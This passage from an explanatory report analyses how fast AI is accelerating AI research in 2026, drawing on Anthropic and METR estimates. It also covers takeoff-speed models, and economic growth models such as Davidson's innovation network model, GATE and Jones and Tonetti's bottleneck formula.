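| Just fast enough for steady growth | Twice as many | Stays the same |

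In the first case, the standard model's prediction still holds. In the second, growth is still explosive but takes longer to accelerate. In the third, automating research may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising. A high r is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in this model.

Trammell argues that AI research can't run entirely in parallel, partly because many calculations within an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. TasteVal's results have the same limitation, because each model had one chip and ran one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster of chips only allows more experiments in each round.

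The other reason is that researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI systems should be better at much of this than people are. A new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, and copies can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large, one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. After that, further gains would again depend on better parallelization technology, which is a research problem too.

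Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually by training copies differently, since an artificial neural network is much easier to change than a brain.

AI could also speed up research without a larger workforce. Each AI researcher could become more capable, as the gains on TasteVal suggest, and this would require no extra coordination. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to start a rival company, so a developer might keep more of the benefit of what they learn. For reasons like these, Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects to the standard evidence for one, and especially to forecasts of its timing.

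Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than parallelization technology has, so historical data provide little evidence of how quickly that technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. They might try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Keeping the time fixed would help distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much that limit can rise.

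## How much is AI speeding up AI research now, and how fast could a takeoff be?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Analysts disagree about whether AI caused most of that acceleration or less than half of it. Code output per engineer has risen much more, to over 45 times its 2024 level. But the speed of a takeoff depends on overall progress, which is different from code output or performance on single tasks.

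### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. That was up from a few per cent before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

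In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so it depends on what they count as leading. The company reported in a securities filing in the autumn of 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The 90% and 26% figures can both be right, because an engineer who decides what to build and has Claude write all the code still leads the work.

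Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In a randomised trial METR ran with AI models from early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower. Today's models are far better, but people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

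### How well AI does single tasks

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The results do show that models improved greatly within a year at a task with a fixed goal and a quick test.

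Claude has also run a whole AI safety project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

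Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

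In all of these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held for all research decisions, the models would beat the researchers overall only if the researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The 64% therefore shows that models are improving, but it is weak evidence about whether they have better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

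Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal benchmark compares AI models with human experts on the same problems. The models design experiments, and another system runs them. The leading models have become about 85 times as efficient with computing power since GPT-4 in 2023. Their efficiency doubled only every 14 months until December 2025, when the current rapid growth began. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, now beats the experts. A run with it cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert, so developers could spend much more on each problem and still save money.

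The models had some bad research habits. The best human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time and gave up sooner on failing ideas.

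Other tests look at the choice of research problem, which TasteVal leaves out, and here AI does worse. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write over 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as the standard, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would also score badly, although nothing in the results suggests that this happened.

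### From 45 times the code to twice the progress

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so they were worth less to the company than four years of its most important research.

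Even if all the code were for research, research would speed up by much less than 45-fold, because code is only one of several inputs. The calculation below uses rough assumptions to show how the gain shrinks at each step.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day writing code and the other half on other work, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0, where σ is the elasticity of substitution), then even eliminating coding time can only double the researcher's output, because it frees only half the day. The rest of the 45-fold increase in code goes unused. If extra code can partly replace the other work (σ = 1), output rises by a factor of √45, or about 6.7.

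The researcher also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

With the same computing power, doubling labour makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast. But software is only part of AI progress, because companies also train their models with more computing power each year. If software accounts for 60% of the normal pace and the rest stays the same, doubling labour makes overall AI progress about 1.3 times as fast.

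| Quantity | If code and other work need fixed proportions | If code can partly replace other work |
|---|---|---|
| Code per researcher | 45 times | 45 times |
| Research output per researcher | 2 times | 6.7 times |
| Pace of software progress | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Pace of overall AI progress | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

A 45-fold rise in code is thus compatible with overall progress anywhere from slightly faster to about twice as fast. The figure could be higher if AI also speeds up the other half of the day, as the results on choosing experiments suggest it now does. It could be lower if the code is longer than it needs to be or goes into products rather than research. Anthropic has also found that code review has become a bottleneck because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

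### How much faster is overall progress?

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April it estimated that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace. In August its public risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR saw the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

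METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, working with Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

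The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

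Unreleased models make a difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and the usual pace otherwise. The internal models released to staff since then do not fit that reading. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

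Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. METR took no payment for the work and was free to publish its main conclusions, so its judgement deserves some weight beyond the public figures. Those figures alone would support any estimate from a small acceleration to a near tripling.

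### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to research without it, while METR compared the present with the past, so their conclusions could differ even if they agreed on all the facts.

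Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power. If research labour and computing power for research both triple, software progress becomes three times as fast in Greenblatt's formula. Tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast, so labour accounts for about 40% of the increase.

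The division is partly a matter of definition, because a company might not have bought the extra chips if AI had not made them so useful. But it matters a great deal for forecasts, because AI's contribution to labour can keep growing as models improve, while a company that has already moved most of its chips to research can't do so again. Tadepalli also concludes that policies limiting computing power for research would be more effective than METR's 80% suggests.

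Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. If overall progress has doubled because of better software alone, software progress must be about 2.5–3 times as fast. She widens the range to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4–9 times. Since each new idea takes more work to find than the last, she thinks the increase needed today may be about tenfold, like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

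Tadepalli's objection applies here too. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast and computing power for research has stayed on trend, Cotra's method implies a 6.3-fold rise in labour. If the company also doubled that computing power relative to the trend, the implied rise is only 3.1-fold. We can't use the staff's own estimates to choose between these figures, because programmers in METR's trial judged their own speed so badly.

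Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has crossed it, while the company wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

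### How fast could a takeoff be?

Takeoff is the transition from AI that helps human researchers to AI that far surpasses them, and its speed is how long this takes. One way to express speed is the number of years of progress at the old pace that would fit into one year. METR estimates that this number is about two. What happens next depends on whether the pace keeps rising.

| What happens to a pace of 2 | Years of old progress in the next year | Years of old progress in the next two years |
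|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| It doubles every year | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| It doubles every six months | 4.3 | 22 |

A single rise from 1 to about 2 is compatible with every row. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year.

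In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much AI would progress through software improvements alone once it can do all AI research. They think it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. Their model's three main inputs are how much AI speeds up software progress at the start, the returns to research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

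The last of these limits the size of an explosion, however fast it is. If software normally becomes twice as efficient every six months and can improve only a thousandfold in total, about ten doublings are left. Even an instantaneous explosion would then bring only five years' worth of ordinary software progress. If software can improve a millionfold, the cap is ten years' worth. Nobody has measured this limit, and historical data on r don't help find it because they show how hard past improvements were.

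**Ord's growth curves.** Ord studies the shape of a takeoff and gives no date for one. Besides his argument that training and testing put a floor under the length of each round of improvement, he shows that the standard formula leaves out a whole class of outcomes. In that formula, the rate of progress is a power of the level of AI technology A, so growth either is no faster than exponential or reaches infinity at a finite date. If instead

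dA/dt = A · log(A),

growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months and the second takes six. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the third and fourth take three months and one and a half, and A becomes infinite after 24 months. If the third doubling instead takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the third and fourth take four months and three. A is then about a thousand times its starting level after 35 months and a million times after 43, but it is always finite. Both paths would be extraordinarily fast, but they are almost the same for the first year and a half, so early data would be a poor guide to which one AI is following.

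Ord also notes that most of these models use A for the efficiency of AI and hold each AI researcher's ability fixed. Developers could also use research to make AI more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence. He therefore regards the standard models as something of a lower bound, which points in the opposite direction from his other results.

The AI Futures Model comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. In the model, the speed of takeoff after AI has automated coding depends heavily on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. With its original inputs, the model gives a 51% chance that improvement in this skill alone could make progress keep accelerating, and a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put in the rate of improvement they measured with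 TasteVal, the chance rose to 88% and the median date moved to late 2028.

They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the skill improves as quickly in real AI research, which involves thousands of chips and vague goals, as it does in tasks with one chip and a reliable score. It also uses the efficiency of the models' experiments rather than the quality of their final results, which has improved far more slowly. A model can reach an expert's result sooner and sooner without getting much beyond it. The new date is best read as showing how sensitive the forecast is to this one input.

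### The record of past forecasts

People who study AI closely disagree about what comes next, and many of them did not foresee the present acceleration. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz says METR's staff did not expect a substantial acceleration either, which was the main thing that surprised him. He puts the pace METR found several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought too fast.

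In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

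This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that rely on progress slowing soon. It is weaker evidence for the fastest takeoff scenarios, because most of the forecasts in it were about benchmarks and revenue. Benchmarks consist mainly of problems with clear answers, on which AI has improved fastest. A forecaster who was far too cautious about FrontierMath could still be right that AI will be slow to learn which research problems are worth solving.

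Todd extends the trend in Anthropic's figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In June, Anthropic thought it most likely that AI would do most of the work while people continued to set the direction and judge the results. It considered a stall unlikely because no ability it could measure had yet stopped improving, but it could not rule out that research judgement would need a new idea rather than just more computing power. The two views differ mainly on research judgement, for which the evidence is still limited. Models do well at choosing the next experiment when the goal is clear, but they still fall short of researchers at judging or proposing the research itself.

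## Can automation in several sectors at once tip the whole economy?

AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, helping to design chips, doing research for other industries, and producing ordinary goods and services. The 2026 growth model of Davidson and colleagues combines these effects. Its equations for automated research include innovational complementarity, meaning that progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive once AI does about 13% of the tasks in every sector, or once it does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. Both thresholds are low partly because the model lets tasks replace one another fairly easily. The model also leaves out the time that firms need to reorganise around AI.

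### From one sector to two

Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, and r, the returns to research, is 0.6. A 10% larger AI workforce eventually makes software about 6% more efficient, so the same chips can run 6% more AI researchers. Those extra researchers improve software by a further 3.6%, the next round adds 2.2%, and the effect dies out.

If the AI workforce also does all chip research, where r is 0.6 as well, a 10% larger workforce makes software about 6% more efficient and provides 6% more computing power per dollar spent on chips. Together these gains make the workforce about 12% larger, and the next round makes it 14.4% larger. The two sectors together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

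Ideas still get harder to find as quickly as before in each sector. Spillovers offset this because every gain in software or chips adds AI researchers to both. The AI workforce has to be split between software and chip research, but if the split stays the same, a 10% larger workforce still means 10% more effort in each.

Forethought made the same argument informally in 2025, before the full model appeared. If AI does all the research, one can add the r values of the loops, and progress accelerates when the total is above 1. Forethought gave the software loop a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the two combined about 75%. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would already be over 80%. The lower figure makes sense because the loops can fail for the same reason, such as extra intelligence not helping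 much with research of any kind.

### AlphaChip

Google already has a small loop of this kind. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges the parts of a circuit on a chip. It places components one at a time on an empty grid and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It first practises on parts of earlier chips, so it improves with experience. It can produce a layout in hours that would take people weeks or months.

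Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in every generation of its AI chip, the TPU, since 2020. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks of the sixth-generation TPU, Trillium. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and its *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* calls the exchange between AI research and chip design a "continuous loop".

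AlphaChip shows how the loop works, but its effect is probably small. Layout is only one step in chip design, and a better Gemini model does not automatically improve AlphaChip. The loop becomes much stronger if general AI systems do the chip research, because any improvement in AI then speeds up the design of the next chip.

AI systems have begun to do some of the work of designing the chips they run on. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the time to design a chip from 18–24 months to less than a year. Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom for running AI models, was ready for manufacture after about nine months. According to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, an AI system built by the start-up Architect Labs designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks. Two human architects wrote the specification. AI models running on Redwood then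 found improvements to its design. So far the design runs on a reprogrammable chip, so its projected performance per watt, 3.4 times that of a comparable Nvidia product, has yet to be confirmed in a manufactured chip.

TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes another project in which people set the goals. AI agents designed a new type of processor, but people chose the 25 test programs that defined what it should be good at. Design is also only part of chip research. Forethought includes research by companies such as TSMC, which manufactures chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that make them. AI's share of all this work could be much smaller than its share of design.

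### Higher output pays for more chips

Davidson and colleagues add an economic feedback loop to the technological one. AI that helps produce goods and services raises output, and a richer economy can buy more chips to run more AI workers.

Suppose an economy always spends the same share of its output on chips, and AI does a share f of production tasks. Labour earns about 60% of income, so 10% more AI workers at first raise output by 0.6 × f × 10%. Some of the extra output pays for buildings and machines, which raise output further, for a total increase of f × 10%. If AI does all production tasks, output rises by 10%, which pays for 10% more chips and so another 10% more AI workers. Each round of growth then produces another of the same size, even if software and chips never improve.

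This agrees with a broader review by Trammell and Korinek, who find that automating all production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

Research outside AI also feeds this loop. For the US economy, r is about 0.32, so 10% more research effort raises total factor productivity by about 3.2%. Output then rises by about 5.3% (3.2/0.6) once investment in buildings and machines has caught up.

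### The condition for explosive growth

The size of the AI workforce depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how much the economy spends on chips. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of the growth rates of all three. With r at about 1 for software and 5 for chips, growth is explosive if

1 × f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(general research) + 1 × f(production) > 1,

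where each f is the share of that sector's tasks that AI does. The left side is the gain in the AI workforce that comes back, through all the loops together, from each 1% that it grows. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, the effect of an improvement grows if the total is above 1 and fades if it is below.

The table works out the total for the two cases.

| Sector | Weight | AI does 13.3% of tasks everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% elsewhere |
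|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Production | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.33 |

In the second case, an AI workforce that grows by 10% makes software 10% more efficient. AI does 5% of the research on chips, so research effort there rises by only 0.5%, but this still improves chips by 2.5%. General research and production together pay for about 0.8% more chips. The workforce therefore grows by about another 13%. Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation of this case to trends in AI progress, and in it output becomes infinite within six years.

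Chip research has the largest weight because its returns have been so high. More efficient software and cheaper chips are equally useful for running more AI workers. But 1% more chip research has historically raised computing power per dollar by about 5%, while 1% more software research has raised software efficiency by about 1%.

Growth also rises below the threshold, slowly at first and then steeply, so extrapolating from the first few per cent of tasks automated would badly underestimate the effect of the next few. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate. A simplified version of the model, built from the equations above, gives a similar result, with long-run growth 1.4 times as fast when 4% of tasks are automated, 2.3 times at 8% and 9 times at 12%.

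However, crossing the threshold would not necessarily cause a sudden change. Davidson and colleagues point out that if the total is only slightly above 1, output might take many decades to become infinite. An economy at 14% automation could look much like one at 12% for a long time.

### How sensitive are the thresholds?

The weights come from estimates of r for human researchers, and some of those estimates cover whole industries or the whole US economy, so the weights may not hold for AI. The next table shows the results for both cases when one estimate is changed at a time.

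| Estimate of r | Equal share of tasks needed in every sector | Total with all software research and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13% | 1.33 |
| Chips: 3 instead of 5 | 18% | 1.23 |
| Chips: 1 instead of 5 | 28% | 1.13 |
| Software: 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% | 0.83 |
| Software: 2 instead of 1 | 12% | 2.33 |

The 13% threshold depends mostly on the returns to chip research, which may be falling. Forethought lowered its estimate of those returns from 6 to 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and accepted that some further reduction was reasonable because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. The second case depends mostly on the returns to software research. Eth and Davidson's plausible range for these, 0.5 to 2, includes values that would prevent an explosion in this case. If they are 0.5, AI would need to do about 8% of the tasks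 in the other sectors instead of 5%.

The assumption about substitution matters even more. The condition holds for an elasticity of substitution σ of 1, which means that enough AI work on some tasks can always make up for scarce human work on others. Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks in a sector and its workforce becomes a million times as large. With σ at 1, the sector's effective labour becomes about six times as large and can keep rising. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, effective labour can never rise more than about 43% above what people could supply alone, so automating a fixed 13% of tasks would not produce an explosion. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. An explosion would then require AI to keep taking over new tasks quickly.

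The simulation has AI take over all its tasks in one jump, which makes the acceleration start too abruptly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If AI did that share of all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, the total would be about 0.59, well short of 1. But the single jump also understates later acceleration, because AI takes over no more tasks after it, while real automation would probably continue to spread.

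Investment rates in the simulation are also unrealistically high. Lower rates would delay a singularity but would not change the threshold, which depends only on chip spending growing in line with output. The supply of AI chips has recently been growing more than threefold a year, while the economy grew by a few per cent. This boom is a poor guide to how fast chip spending could grow over many years, because chip spending can't outgrow the economy forever and its growth must eventually be funded through the economic loop.

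The time it takes to make chips casts further doubt on the six-year figure. Ord discusses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord objects that there are practical limits to how quickly new generations of faster chips can be produced. Jalapeño took nine months to design, and at that pace only eight designs could follow one another in six years, even if manufacturing took no time. Software can go through many more rounds than that, so an explosion within six years would have to come mostly from software, while chips improved in a few large steps.

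### GATE, where investment responds

Davidson and colleagues fix investment rates in advance, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* lets investment respond to how useful AI becomes. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital to get the most value from consumption over time. More computing power allows AI to do more tasks and adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can already do. The extra output then pays for more investment.

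The planner can't expand everything at once, because building quickly costs more. Adding I units of ordinary capital to an existing stock of K costs

I + aI²/(2K),

where a says how steeply the cost of haste rises. If K is 100 and a is 2 years, adding 10 units in a year costs 11, but adding 100 units costs 200. GATE has a similar cost for expanding the stock of chips.

GATE's assumptions are more conservative than the innovation network model's in two ways. First, its σ is about 0.6, so every task is essential. Second, AI does not automate research. Better chips and software come from spending on research, and total factor productivity in the rest of the economy stays fixed. GATE therefore includes the economic loop but no direct loop from AI workers to research.

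Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the standard inputs, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do about 50 to 70% of them. These rates depend on automation continuing to spread. If it stopped at 30%, even unlimited digital workers could raise the economy's effective labour only about 2.5-fold.

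Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles to their model at once. Developers undervalued research because others would get part of the benefit, investors thought there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30%, and workers couldn't move to new tasks when AI took over their old ones. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

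The first of these obstacles resembles the externalities in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, and by itself it hardly changed how much the planner invested in AI at the start. Those externalities may still be important, because only developers of chips and AI software do research in GATE. Banks and hospitals don't have to do their own research before AI becomes useful to them, so the model can't show what happens when suppliers and users wait for each other.

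GATE's near-term predictions are a reason for doubt. With the standard inputs, the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do much of their work. Accounting for the undervaluation of research and for investors' uncertainty lowers the share of world output invested from 24% to about 15%, still far above real investment. The model also predicted 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely.

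They take the gap in investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But they couldn't identify the gap's main cause, and they note that AI development may do harm that investors ignore. Investors may also know of obstacles that the model omits. Potlogea and Ho say GATE is meant for qualitative conclusions, and it is more convincing for those. It shows that the economic loop can raise growth a great deal even when tasks are essential, provided that automation spreads quickly and investment follows.

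GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, because its software research depends on spending from the whole economy. Software could improve by many orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew by more than about 1,000% in the same year. Davidson and colleagues' model doesn't have this restriction, because AI workers in it improve software directly.

### Research without reorganisation

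Davidson and colleagues capture one part of the complements problem well. In the classic models, a better general-purpose technology makes its users' research more rewarding. In their model, AI also does some of that research, and the results raise output and investment, which expands the AI workforce. If AI designs a better medical scanner, for example, the productivity gain counts as general research and helps pay for more chips.

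The model does not explain adoption, such as how a hospital comes to use the scanner. The shares in the condition are the tasks AI actually does, which may be far fewer than those it can do. Suppose AI could do 40% of the tasks in every sector. If everyone used it fully, the total would be about 3.0, far above the threshold. If firms had reorganised only enough to use it for a quarter of those tasks, AI would do 10% of the tasks in each sector, and the total would be 0.75, below the threshold. Similarly, American factories had access to the electric motor for decades before it supplied most of their power.

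GATE has the same gap, since its shares describe what AI can do. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that it does not explicitly model how technology spreads through the economy or the robots needed for manual work. It also leaves out market power, which could keep the price of AI high and its use low.

Adding up the loops also assumes that each improvement reaches the people or systems that need it. Google can pass results between its AI researchers and its chip designers, but most companies would have to share theirs with outsiders. According to Huxiu, the main barrier to AI in chip design is access to data and designs, because most real designs and engineering experience stay inside the chip companies. Keeping this knowledge private lowers AI's share of chip research, the sector with the largest weight.

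These omissions matter much less if AI automates software research first. When AI does 13.3% of the tasks everywhere, general research and production supply a fifth of the total, so slow adoption outside the AI and chip industries would be enough to prevent an explosion. When AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, general research and production supply only 0.08 of the total of 1.33. AI could then improve faster and faster inside a few companies while most other firms were still learning to use it.

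## How far do weak links slow economic growth?

The low thresholds in the innovation network model depend on an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. Many economists think σ is well below 1 for the economy as a whole, which would mean that weak links limit total output. The most detailed version of this argument comes from two Stanford economists, Christopher Tonetti and Charles Jones. Jones also built the 1995 model of idea production. Growth can eventually explode even in Tonetti and Jones's model, and they disagree with people who expect an explosion soon mainly about how fast machines will take over the tasks that people still do.

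### An infinite supply of software

Suppose the economy produces its output Y from software, S, and everything else, N:

Y^ρ = aS^ρ + bN^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights a and b are constants. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so S^ρ shrinks towards zero as S grows. In competitive markets, software's share of income is s = aS^ρ/Y^ρ, which leaves bN^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ for everything else. Now let the supply of software become infinite while N stays the same. The software term disappears, and the new output Y′ is given by

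Y′^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ, so Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

If software is 2% of the economy and σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of software raises output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. At this value of σ, inputs combine like the times of successive steps in a job. If a job takes 2 minutes of software work and 98 minutes of other work, making the software work instant saves 2 of the 100 minutes. Doubling the supply of software saves 1 minute, and increasing it tenfold saves 1.8.

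In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the formula to software and to all cognitive work. They assume that cognitive work earns half of labour income, or a third of all income. The table gives output as a multiple of its present level, and adds a case in which machines do 95% of the economy's work infinitely well.

| What becomes infinite | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
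|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly all work | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The gain from software is small in every column, but the gain from cognitive work depends heavily on σ. If σ were 1, any of these changes would make output infinite.

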